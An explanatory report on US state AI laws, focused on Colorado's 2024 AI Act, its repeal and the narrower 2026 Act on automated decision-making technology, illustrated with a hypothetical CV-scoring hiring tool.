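# Colorado's Rewritten AI Act and the Patchwork of US State AI Laws

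## How US states came to regulate AI

Most US law specific to artificial intelligence (AI) comes from the states. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, and since 2023 state legislatures have passed laws on hiring software, companion chatbots, faked sexual images, police reports and the safety practices of the largest AI companies. Colorado was the first state to pass a broad AI law, Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 Act), which covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 Act), which repealed the 2024 Act before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower law.

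The number of state AI bills grew from fewer than 200 in 2023 to 635 in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a bill tracker from the government-relations firm MultiState. Chelsea Canada, who follows technology policy for the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the legislatures' shared research body, said a key driver was the lack of movement in Congress. In remarks that PYMNTS (2025) reported, she compared AI with data privacy, where many states wrote their own laws because no federal standard existed. Connecticut and California have since combined the two subjects by putting rules on automated decisions in their existing privacy laws, according to *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a survey for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

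### Why a state may act where Congress has not

The US Constitution gives Congress a list of powers, including the power to regulate interstate commerce, and leaves the rest to the states or the people. States have a general power, known as the police power, to pass laws for the health, safety and welfare of their residents, and they have long used it to address consumer fraud, insurance, medical licensing and employment. Congress could probably regulate most commercial AI under its commerce power. If it does not, states may act within constitutional limits. For instance, a state law may not violate free speech or equal protection, or discriminate against businesses from other states.

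When Congress legislates, federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. This is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. A court can also infer preemption when the federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state ones, when a company cannot obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do.

Federal statutes differ in how much state law they preempt. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, sets minimum standards, so stricter state privacy rules remain in force. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services, an area where Congress had just removed most federal controls. A federal AI statute could follow HIPAA, in which case companies would still have to keep track of every stricter state law, or it could follow the airline act, in which case they might face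 no rules at all on some subjects.

### How an attorney general enforces consumer law

Many state AI laws are enforced by the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, whom voters elect in 43 states. The attorney general also enforces the consumer protection statute that every state has against unfair or deceptive business practices. A case may start from consumer complaints, a news report or the office's own inquiries. The office can demand documents and testimony before it files anything in court. It may then settle, with the company promising to change its conduct and often paying money, or sue for a court order, compensation for consumers and civil penalties. Statutes commonly set those penalties per violation, so the total can be large when a company has used the same software on thousands of people.

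A legislature can attach an AI law to this existing system by declaring that a breach of the new law is an unfair or deceptive trade practice. Colorado did so in the 2026 Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm's analysis. The Act also gives companies a cure period, which is time to fix a violation before the state may bring an enforcement action. It rules out a private right of action, so people whose rights a company violates cannot sue it under the Act, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from a privacy advocacy group, points out. Leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone spares businesses private suits over faulty notices, but it also makes enforcement depend on one office's budget and priorities.

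### Developers, deployers and the biased score

Suppose a software firm sells a tool that scores job applicants' CVs from 0 to 100, and a hospital chain buys it and interviews everyone who scores 70 or more. State AI laws call the software firm the developer, because it makes or sells the system, and the hospital chain the deployer, because it uses the system to make decisions about people. The laws give them different duties because the developer knows what data went into the tool and where it tends to fail, while the deployer knows who applied and how much weight the score carried.

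Choosing whom to interview is a consequential decision, meaning one that affects a person's access to something important, such as a job, a home, a loan, insurance, health care or schooling. California calls this a "significant decision". The tool is automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which processes personal data and computes an output that people use in decisions about a person. States differ on how large a part the output must play before the law applies.

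Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of the men and 60 of the women reach 70, so the pass rates are 50% and 30%. If the developer had set the tool to take points off for being a woman, that would be disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as sex or race. But suppose the tool instead takes points off for gaps in employment, and more of the women in this pool have spent time at home with children. The same pass rates would then show disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms one protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it.

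In 1978, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio here is 0.6. But disparate impact is not automatically illegal. Under federal employment law, the hospital chain could defend the practice as job-related and a business necessity. An applicant could still win by showing that the chain refused to adopt a less harmful method that would have served it as well.

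Much of the argument over state AI law is about whether to cover only intentional discrimination or discriminatory impact as well. Software that learns from past hiring can pick up patterns like the employment gap without anyone intending it, so a law that covers only intentional discrimination will miss many biased scores. A law that also covers impact exposes companies to liability for results they did not intend and may not have noticed. The 2024 Act defined "algorithmic discrimination" to include both unlawful differential treatment and unlawful differential impact. Texas took a narrower approach in 2025 with an act under which disparate impact alone does not prove intent to discriminate, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025).

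### Four kinds of state AI law

The hiring tool falls under the first kind of state AI law, rules on decisions about people. Some of these rules cover many fields, as Colorado's do, and others cover only one. Nebraska, for example, prohibits health insurers' reviewers from denying care as medically unnecessary based solely on an algorithm's output. The narrow rules have passed much more easily. MultiState found that no state enacted a broad algorithmic discrimination bill in 2025, though Virginia's reached the governor. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026), who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, describes a near-total collapse of such broad protections. But Brennen also counted at least six new state laws on health insurers' use of AI in the first half of 2026.

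The broad bills drew on risk-based regulation, which places the heaviest duties on the uses of AI that can do the most harm. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sorts AI into four tiers. The first tier covers practices that the Act bans outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. The second covers high-risk systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and school admissions. Their providers must manage risks, document the system, check the quality of its data and make human oversight possible, and they must show that it meets these requirements before it goes on the market. The third tier requires only disclosure: chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. Everything else, such as spam filters and most video games, is minimal-risk and carries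 almost no new duties. Colorado's 2024 Act borrowed the term "high-risk" and built its duties around consequential decisions, but it did not require proof of compliance before a system went on the market.

The second kind, which has by far the most laws, covers chatbots and synthetic media (images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered). MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 67 deepfake laws among that year's 144 new laws. Most such laws punish the person who makes or spreads the fake, but a few bind companies. Texas, for example, requires AI apps and websites that host sexual deepfakes to take them down within 72 hours of a reasonable request. Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, came later. California and New York passed the first in 2025, and Brennen counted 14 more by 1 July 2026, eight in states under full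 Republican control and six in states under full Democratic control. Most require a warning that the chatbot is not human, along with precautions against self-harm and against sexual content involving minors.

The third kind of regulation places duties on frontier developers, the very few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's governor vetoed a first attempt in 2024 and signed a lighter bill, SB 53, in 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report to the state on catastrophic risks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states that have enacted such oversight. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. Connecticut adopted only one part of this approach, protection for whistleblowers at frontier companies.

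Finally, some state laws govern the government's own use of AI. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* found that public-sector governance was the most common theme of that year's bills, accounting for 223 of them. California requires police to disclose when they have used AI to write a report. Government Technology (2025) reported that Texas set up a system for transparent use of AI across its agencies through Senate Bill 1964. These laws seldom bind private companies directly, but a company that sells software to an agency will find their requirements in the purchasing terms.

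Some acts fall into more than one category. For example, Texas's HB 149, passed in 2025, bans certain private uses of AI and imposes duties on state agencies.

### How many bills, and what the counts include

NCSL tracked 1,033 AI-related bills in 2025, according to Gluck and colleagues. Canada put the number enacted that year at about 100, but she was speaking in the autumn, before the year's last bills were signed. MultiState counted 1,208 bills and 145 laws for the whole of 2025. For 2026, *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026), a personal review of the year, quotes NCSL figures of 1,539 bills introduced and 280 enacted.

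These counts are very broad. NCSL's 2025 list includes bills on schools, criminal law, elections, energy and state budgets, and only about 30% of those that Gluck and colleagues classified would have put an obligation on industry. MultiState's count also includes measures on self-driving cars, facial recognition and committees to study AI. The firm found 28 laws in 2025 that place a mandate on private developers or deployers. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* uses its own criteria and counts 27 laws in 14 states over three years. The smaller figures are more useful to a company that wants to know what it must do.

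It is also unclear whether states enacted more AI laws in 2026. Brennen counted 109 in 29 states by 1 July, compared with 121 in 39 states by the same date a year earlier. The NCSL figure of 280 does not contradict this slower start, because it covers nearly five more months and probably a wider range of subjects.

Democrats sponsor most of the bills, but Republican bills are more likely to pass. In the smaller set of industry-focused bills that Gluck and colleagues followed in 2025, Republicans were the main sponsors of about 25% of those introduced and 40% of those enacted. This may be partly because Republicans more often sponsored bills on government use and strategy, which require less of companies.

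### The main acts in six states

Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch* reported that Connecticut enacted further laws on AI and privacy in 2026. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a trade association's summary, reported that California also added several laws that year, on chatbots and digital replicas. The main earlier measures in those two states appear below, with those of Colorado, Utah, Texas and Virginia.

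| State | Bill or rule | Status | Effective date | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | SB 24-205 (the 2024 Act) | Signed 17 May 2024; repealed 14 May 2026 | Never (last set for 30 June 2026) | Decisions about people |
| Colorado | SB 26-189 (the 2026 Act) | Signed 14 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Decisions about people |
| Utah | SB 149 | Signed March 2024; amended 2025 | 1 May 2024 | Chatbots and synthetic media |
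| Utah | SB 226 | Signed March 2025 | 7 May 2025 | Chatbots and synthetic media |
| Utah | HB 452 | Signed March 2025 | 7 May 2025 | Chatbots and synthetic media |
| Texas | HB 149 | Signed June 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Decisions about people; government use |
| Texas | SB 1964 | Signed June 2025 | 1 September 2025 | Government use |
| Virginia | HB 2094 | Vetoed March 2025 | Never | Decisions about people |
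| Connecticut | SB 2 (2025) | Passed the Senate only | Never | Decisions about people |
| Connecticut | SB 1295 | Signed June 2025 | 1 July 2026 | Decisions about people |
| California | Privacy agency's ADMT regulations | Approved September 2025 | 1 January 2026; ADMT duties from 1 January 2027 | Decisions about people |
| California | SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers |
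| California | SB 243 | Signed October 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Chatbots and synthetic media |

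## Duty of care and impact assessments: Colorado's 2024 Act and its repeal

Most of the duties in Colorado's 2024 Act applied before any harm had occurred. A company that sold or used AI to help decide who got a job, a loan or a home would have had to check the system for bias, record the results, tell the people affected and report discrimination to the attorney general. The legislature delayed the start of these duties from 1 February 2026 to 30 June, then repealed the Act before they took effect, so there is no evidence from practice of how well it would have worked.

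### Which systems counted as high-risk

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the original Act, defined a high-risk system as one that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making it. A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident got something, or on its cost or terms, in any of eight areas: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

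An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. If a hospital chain interviewed every applicant who scored 70 or more, the score would have decided who got an interview, so the tool would plainly have been high-risk. The score would probably also have counted if a recruiter read every CV and looked at the score only when two candidates seemed equally good. It would still have assisted the decision and could have changed who got the interview, and the test set no minimum weight.

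The Act excluded systems intended for narrow procedural tasks, along with listed everyday technologies such as calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and spam filters. But a listed technology lost its exclusion if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. The same test determined whether a system was high-risk, so the list may have reassured companies without exempting much. For example, a spreadsheet with an AI feature that ranked applicants was high-risk despite the list, while one that only stored their names would not have been high-risk even without it.

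The duties targeted algorithmic discrimination based on protected traits, including race, sex, age, disability, reproductive health, veteran status and limited proficiency in English. A company could still use a system solely to test itself for discrimination, or to widen a pool of applicants in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

### What a developer owed

A developer had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The duty covered only the system's intended and contracted uses. It resembled the duty in ordinary negligence law, which makes people liable for harm they cause through carelessness. If the CV tool was biased, its developer would have breached the duty only if a careful company would have foreseen the problem and done more about it.

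Most of the developer's other duties required it to share information. The software firm would have had to give the hospital chain a summary of the training data, the tool's known limits and discrimination risks, a description of how it had tested the tool and reduced bias, and instructions for using and monitoring it. Where feasible, it would also have had to supply what the chain needed to write its own impact assessment. It could have done this with, for example, a model card, a short standard description of a model's purpose, data and performance. The firm would also have had to list on its website the types of high-risk system it sold and explain how it managed their risks. It would not have had to disclose trade secrets.

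If a developer's own testing showed that its tool had probably discriminated, or a customer credibly reported that it had, the developer had 90 days to disclose the risk to the attorney general and every known customer. This could have been one of the more useful parts of the Act, because a developer that hears from several customers can warn all of them about a pattern that a single hospital may have too few applicants to notice.

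### What a deployer owed

The deployer owed the same reasonable care and had further obligations. It needed a risk management programme, consisting of written principles, procedures and named staff for finding and reducing discrimination, and had to review it regularly for as long as it used the system. The programme had to be reasonable in light of a recognised standard, the deployer's size and the sensitivity of its data. The Act named two standards: the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

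The impact assessment was the most demanding document. The hospital chain would have had to complete one for the CV tool, repeat it at least once a year, and do so again within 90 days of any deliberate change that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. The assessment had to cover:

- the tool's purpose, uses, context and benefits;
- any known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken against them;
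- the kinds of data that went in and the outputs that came out;
- any data the chain had used to customise the tool;
- the metrics used to judge its performance and limits;
- what the chain told applicants about it;
- how the chain monitored it after deployment.

One assessment could cover several comparable systems, and an assessment written for another law would count if it was similar in scope. The chain had to keep its assessments for three years after it stopped using the tool.

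Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) describes these as "bias audit requirements", which makes them sound stricter than they were. The Act did not require an outside auditor, a particular statistical test or a pass mark such as the four-fifths rule, and the chain could have written the assessment itself. A separate duty to review each system every year for algorithmic discrimination was closer to an audit. The attorney general could have added detail by rule.

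Before the decision, the chain had to tell applicants that it was using the tool, describe the tool in plain language and mention any right to opt out of profiling under Colorado's privacy law. After a rejection, it had to give the main reasons, including how and how much the tool had contributed, what type of data the tool had used and where the data came from. The applicant could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. In the example, 240 of the 400 applicants scored below 70, and nearly all of them could have appealed if they were Colorado residents.

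A deployer that discovered its system had caused algorithmic discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Companies using any AI system, not only high-risk ones, had to tell consumers they were dealing with AI unless it was obvious.

### Presumption, defence and exemptions

Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, through the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. The 2024 Act set no penalty amounts, so the Consumer Protection Act's penalties applied.

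"Reasonable care" is a vague standard, so the Act gave companies a way to show that they had met it. If the attorney general sued the hospital chain for carelessness, and the chain proved that it had met the Act's requirements for risk programmes, assessments, reviews and notices, the court would presume that it had used reasonable care. The attorney general could still rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the assessment had found the gap between men's and women's pass rates and managers had ignored it.

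A company that had broken the Act could also raise an affirmative defence, but it had to prove two things. The first was that it had found and cured the violation itself, through feedback it had encouraged, an internal review or adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail). A company that learned of the violation from press coverage would probably not have qualified. The second was that it was following the NIST framework together with ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent framework.

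Both protections applied only when the attorney general sued. A rejected applicant could not sue for a breach of the Act itself but could still bring an ordinary discrimination claim, and neither protection would have helped the chain against that claim.

Small businesses could be exempt from some of the Act's duties. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk programme, the impact assessment and the website statement if it did not train the system on its own data, used it as the developer intended and gave consumers any suitable assessment the developer supplied. It still had to use reasonable care, notify consumers and offer appeals. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms counted as compliant, as did banks whose examiners applied equivalent rules. The Act also excluded many systems approved by a federal agency, such as the Food and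 Drug Administration.

### The case for duties before use

A woman who scored 62 because of a gap in her employment learns only that she did not get an interview. She cannot see the difference between men's and women's pass rates, and she may not know that software scored her at all. Discrimination law mostly depends on someone like her suspecting a wrong and complaining. According to The Colorado Sun's *Attempt to tweak Colorado's first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025), Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labour federation, argued to senators in 2025 that workers do not know when or how companies use AI on them because the companies will not say.

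An impact assessment requires the company that has the data to examine the tool before it has rejected many people. Labour, civil-rights and consumer groups supported the Act largely for this reason. *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)*, a slide presentation by a public interest coalition including the ACLU of Colorado and Consumer Reports, lists impact assessments and direct notice among the features the coalition liked. The coalition also liked the broad definition of covered systems because it would be harder for companies to evade.

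The argument is sound, but it depends on somebody checking the assessments, which would have stayed in company files. The attorney general could demand them, but the Act exempted them from the state's open-records law and gave applicants to larger companies no right to read them. A deployer could have written a bland assessment that might never have been read outside the company. The reporting duty may even have given companies a reason not to look very hard for discrimination, since the 90 days began only when they discovered it. But a company that did not look would have lost the presumption of reasonable care. It is hard to guess which incentive would have been stronger.

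### Objections and replies

Many companies objected first to the Act's breadth. In an open letter of June 2024, Governor Polis, Attorney General Weiser and Senate Majority Leader Rodriguez (2024) acknowledged businesses' concern about an "overly broad definition" of AI. Weiser later added that AI is hard to separate from ordinary software, since more and more software uses it. Logan Cerkovnik, who runs the Denver AI company Thumper.ai, told Colorado Newsline he worried that a bank might misuse a general-purpose tool to judge loan applications and then blame the company that made it (*Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*, 2024).

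The Act partly addressed Cerkovnik's worry, because a developer answered only for intended and contracted uses. Robert Rodriguez, the Act's main sponsor, also pointed out that the bill had started out much broader. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, the first version would have required developers of general-purpose models to document their training content and copyright policies, and developers of any system that generated synthetic media to mark it as such. Rodriguez dropped these parts and kept the core, which he described as high-risk discrimination. But the broad "substantial factor" test remained, and clearer drafting would not have resolved the disagreement over it, because the coalition wanted the test to be broad.

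The second objection was cost. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, asked for a veto because of the "extensive disclosure requirements". *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026), from the Colorado business news site The Sum & Substance, reported that some companies and educational institutions feared appeals would take up most of their staff. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the law, argued in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) that deployers should disclose their use of AI but should not have to write costly impact assessments. He said many deployers were unprepared for the task and policing them all would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his department. He wanted developers to do the assessments, with start-ups exempt.

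This argument has some merit, because a hospital chain knows less about the CV tool than the firm that built it. But the developer cannot know who applies to the hospital or that the hospital has chosen a cut-off of 70, and the disparity may depend on both. Neither the June 2024 letter nor Weiser's testimony gives a figure for the cost. Forseth replied that the sponsors had already given industry 90% of what it wanted, and that companies could not agree among themselves on the rest.

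Another concern was liability for unintended results. In his signing statement, Polis objected that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". That overstates the Act's novelty, because federal employment law had recognised disparate impact for decades. It also leaves out the standard of reasonable care, under which an unintended disparity was not by itself a breach. The Act was new in requiring companies to search for disparities in advance, across eight areas of life, and to report the unlawful ones to the state.

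Finally, some opponents thought that existing law was enough. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that nobody had comprehensively studied the gaps in current law before the bill appeared. Kouri Marshall, of Chamber of Progress, argued that Colorado's civil rights protections already applied to algorithms, and that the legislature should close any loopholes sector by sector. The sponsors could accept that these protections applied, but they were concerned that a right against discrimination is of little use to people who cannot tell that a system has discriminated against them.

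### From signing to repeal

Rodriguez introduced the bill on 10 April 2024, and it passed on 8 May, the last day of the session. He had worked with a Connecticut senator on matching bills, but as the Colorado votes approached, Connecticut's governor announced that he would veto that state's version. Polis's administration urged Rodriguez to settle for a task force, but he continued with the bill, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). The same article reports that the attorney general's office, by contrast, testified at this stage that the bill had too few guardrails.

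Polis signed the Act on 17 May, but wrote that it created a "complex compliance regime" and asked the legislature to reconsider it before 2026. Industry was divided. Pluribus News reported in *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill* that the software company Workday called the Act a critical first step and congratulated Polis on signing. But a week after the signing, a group of trade associations wrote to Polis that the law was not ready for implementation and left most of their concerns unaddressed (AFSA, *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis*, 2024).

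Polis and colleagues, including Rodriguez, signed the open letter of 13 June less than four weeks after Rodriguez's bill became law. They planned to narrow the definition of AI, concentrate on developers, and treat the consumer's right of appeal as a right to complain to the attorney general. They also planned to replace "a proactive disclosure regime" with the traditional one, in which the attorney general investigates after the fact, a change that would have removed much of the reason for the Act.

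A task force then spent months on revisions but reached little agreement. In late April 2025 Rodriguez introduced the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), which would have deleted the duty of care and the reports to the attorney general. It would also have tied algorithmic discrimination to violations of existing anti-discrimination law, exempted some start-ups and postponed many duties to January 2027. But it kept the deployer's impact assessments and widened them to cover accessibility, labour law and privacy. This may help to explain why companies, which also had only a week to read the bill, disliked it despite its concessions.

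At the hearing on 5 May 2025, the Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, three other trade groups asked for amendments, and the AFL-CIO was neutral, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). Jenifer Waller, head of the Colorado Bankers Association, warned that the bill's wording could extend the law to every declined card payment. Rodriguez moved to shelve his bill, and the committee agreed 5 to 2. Later that day, Polis, Weiser, Denver's mayor and three Democratic members of Congress asked legislators to delay the Act until January 2027. The session ended two days later without further action.

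Polis called a special session for August 2025, partly to deal with the Act. On 21 August a Senate committee rejected, by 3 votes to 2, a bill by the Republican Mark Baisley to repeal the Act, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-008* (2025). The same day, a House sponsor withdrew a bill that would have narrowed the Act and delayed it to August 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB25B-1009* (2025). Attempts at a rewrite stalled over liability. One proposal would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, which generally means that a person who wins a case can collect the full damages from either. Legislators settled for delaying the Act to 30 June 2026. The delay bill passed the Senate on 25 August and the House on 26 August, and Polis signed it on 28 August, according to Plural Policy's bill-tracking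 page *SB 25B-004* (2025).

In October 2025 Polis formed a new working group of business, education, labour and civil-rights representatives, which met behind closed doors. On 17 March 2026 he announced that it had unanimously agreed on a draft. The draft would replace the old Act's preventive duties with notices, explanations and human review, and would divide liability between developer and deployer according to each one's share of responsibility. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the "audit requirements" had been removed.

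Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 Act on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. Rodriguez and three other Democrats introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May. In *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Colorado House Democrats said the bill would enact many of the working group's recommendations.

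Its first hearing, on 5 May, was very different from the one a year earlier. The ACLU of Colorado, a disability coalition, the hospital association and the Colorado Technology Association supported the bill. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, a communications workers' union and Consumer Reports wanted amendments. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists no witness against it.

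The vote counts below come from the Colorado General Assembly's official bill pages for *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

| Vote | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, third reading | 23–11 (3 May 2024) | 34–1 (7 May 2026) |
| House, third reading | 41–22 (8 May 2024) | 57–6 (9 May 2026) |
| Senate, final passage after House amendments | 28–7 (8 May 2024) | 34–1 (12 May 2026) |

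Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that it eliminated the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. The new law also eliminated the reports to the attorney general. In *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Rodriguez told CBS News that the first law had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was maybe a little ahead of his time.

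### What the order of events explains

The timing suggests that the federal lawsuit does not explain the repeal well. The working group published its draft 23 days before xAI sued, and Rodriguez had proposed deleting the duty of care more than 11 months before the suit. The suit may have made legislators more willing to vote for the replacement, but they already had reason to hurry because the session was ending and the old Act would take effect on 30 June. The final bill left out the exception for efforts to increase diversity, which the Justice Department had challenged. But that exception qualified the definition of algorithmic discrimination, and it had little purpose once the duties based on that definition were gone.

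Wider federal pressure is harder to rule out. The Trump administration had criticised the Act before the group finished its work, and the members surely knew that. But Polis had made his main objections in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

Industry pressure fits the dates better. It began before Polis signed the Act, and the June 2024 letter was an explicit response to complaints from Colorado businesses. It continued into 2026, when critics blamed the Act for the decision of Palantir, a large data-analysis company, to move its headquarters from Denver to Miami, though their blame is weak evidence of why the company moved. But industry pressure doesn't explain the failure in 2025. If companies had simply been getting their way, they would have accepted the bill that removed the duty of care, or won a full repeal that August.

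The 2024 Act had drafting faults. Its list of exclusions did little, and its right of appeal was very wide. The legislature passed it in four weeks, a pace that Weiser criticised. But legislators can correct such faults while keeping a law's main duties, so removing the duty of care and the impact assessments was a policy decision.

The governor's doubts probably mattered most, because they gave the law's critics a way to get it changed. Polis had preferred a task force before the bill passed, and he asked for changes the day he signed it. He later called the special session and convened the group that wrote the draft. He also backed a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, as EPIC notes. Even so, two years passed without a rewrite. Agreement came only after the working group found a way to divide liability, the issue that had defeated the August attempts.

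It is less clear why labour and civil-rights groups gave up duties they had defended. They may have concluded that the old Act would never take effect, since the legislature had delayed it once and its sponsor had offered to remove its central duty. The replacement at least gave people notice and a chance of human review. But the group negotiated in private, and the public record does not show what each side traded.

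## Notice, explanation and human review: Colorado's 2026 Act

Under the 2026 Act, the hospital chain no longer has to look for bias in its CV tool, but it must tell applicants that it uses the tool and explain the tool's part in each rejection. If an applicant asks, it must also have a person review the application, if that is commercially reasonable. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies these duties to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

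The start date has confused people, partly because of how the bill is written. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) told readers in June that they were about to gain a right to appeal, but 30 June was the old Act's date. The bill's last sections postpone the whole new Act to January 2027, including its repeal of the 2024 Act, and bring forward only a few parts, mainly the attorney general's duty to write rules. Read literally, this left the 2024 Act on the statute book on 30 June, when its duties were due to start. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), issued in August, even cited a section of the old Act as part of the attorney general's authority. But Morrison Foerster concluded that the 2024 Act would not take effect, and the question has had little practical importance because only the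 attorney general could have enforced the old duties, and a federal court had barred him from acting on any violation before it ruled on xAI's request to block the law.

### Is the CV tool covered?

The Act applies to a tool if it is ADMT and its output materially influences a consequential decision. The CV tool is ADMT because its scores help to "make, guide, or assist" decisions about individuals. Much simpler software might also qualify, because the 2026 Act requires only computation. The 2024 Act covered only AI, which it defined as systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. Under the 2026 Act, a program that gave applicants two points for a nursing degree and one for each year of experience would probably count.

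The Act excludes some technologies, including calculators, databases, spell-checkers, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and contain no machine learning. The exclusions now apply even when these technologies are a substantial factor in a consequential decision. If the chain put the same points formula in an ordinary spreadsheet and a recruiter worked through the results, the Act probably would not apply, even though the applicants would get identical scores.

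General-purpose chatbots have a separate exclusion, which applies only if nobody has marketed, configured or intended the chatbot for use in consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits that use. Suppose a recruiter at the hospital chain ignores the policy, pastes 400 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best 160. The exclusion would probably fail, because the recruiter intended to use the chatbot for a consequential decision. The chain would then owe applicants the notices, but the chatbot's developer would owe the chain no documents, because the developer never sold it for hiring. This partly addresses AI companies' worry in 2024 that they would be blamed for a customer's misuse.

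Choosing whom to interview is still a consequential decision. The Act keeps all eight of the 2024 Act's areas except legal services. Employment now means work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so the chain's choice among self-employed contractors appears to fall outside the Act.

The bill also lists nine kinds of activity that do not count as consequential decisions. Several are harmless, such as routine scheduling and directing customers to the right department, but the exclusions for advertising and fraud prevention could matter more. Because advertising is excluded, the Act would not cover software that showed the chain's job advertisement mostly to men. The 2024 Act excluded anti-fraud technology only if it did not use facial recognition and was not a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Under the new Act, a person who loses a benefit because software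 flagged the claim as suspicious may have no rights, although the wording could be read differently.

Finally, the score must materially influence the decision, which means it must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The attorney general is defining this further by rule. A cut-off of 70 clearly meets the test. If a recruiter instead reads every CV and looks at the score only when two candidates seem equally good, the candidate who lost the tie-break would be covered, but one whom the recruiter rejected without looking at the score would not. The 2024 Act required only that the score be capable of altering the outcome.

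On wording alone, the new test is slightly narrower than the old one, although PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), which reports an analysis by the law firm Mintz, describes it as broader. Mintz is right that a company cannot escape the law just by keeping a human reviewer, but that was already true under the 2024 Act.

The 2026 Act protects more people than the 2024 Act, which covered only Colorado residents. It also covers anyone whom a company doing business in Colorado evaluates for an opportunity there, so a nurse in Wyoming who applies for a job in Denver has the same rights as a local applicant.

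### What the software firm must supply

The firm that made the CV tool must give the hospital chain:

- a statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of data that went into training it, as far as the firm knows them;
- its known limitations and risks, and when not to use it;
- instructions for using and monitoring it and for human review;
- whatever else the chain reasonably needs to write its notices to applicants.

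The firm may hold back trade secrets. If it withholds information that the chain needs for its notices, it must tell the chain that it has done so.

The new Act covers only "known" risks, while the 2024 Act also covered reasonably foreseeable ones and required an account of bias testing. (The phrase "reasonably foreseeable uses" comes from the old Act, although PYMNTS lists such uses among the things developers must still document.) A firm that has never compared the tool's scores for men and women therefore has no known disparity to report. The hospital chain could ask for test results before it buys, and a large customer might get them, but the Act does not require the firm to produce any.

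The firm also has a new duty to tell the chain, within a reasonable time, if it releases a version that is likely to score CVs differently in a way that matters. Public release notes are enough if the firm alerts each customer to them. This should help a deployer that tested the tool when buying it and would otherwise not know that those test results were out of date.

Both companies must keep records showing they complied, the firm for three years after it creates each record and the chain for three years after each decision. The records can include version numbers and change logs, so it should be possible to tell which version scored a particular applicant. The chain does not have to record pass rates by sex or race.

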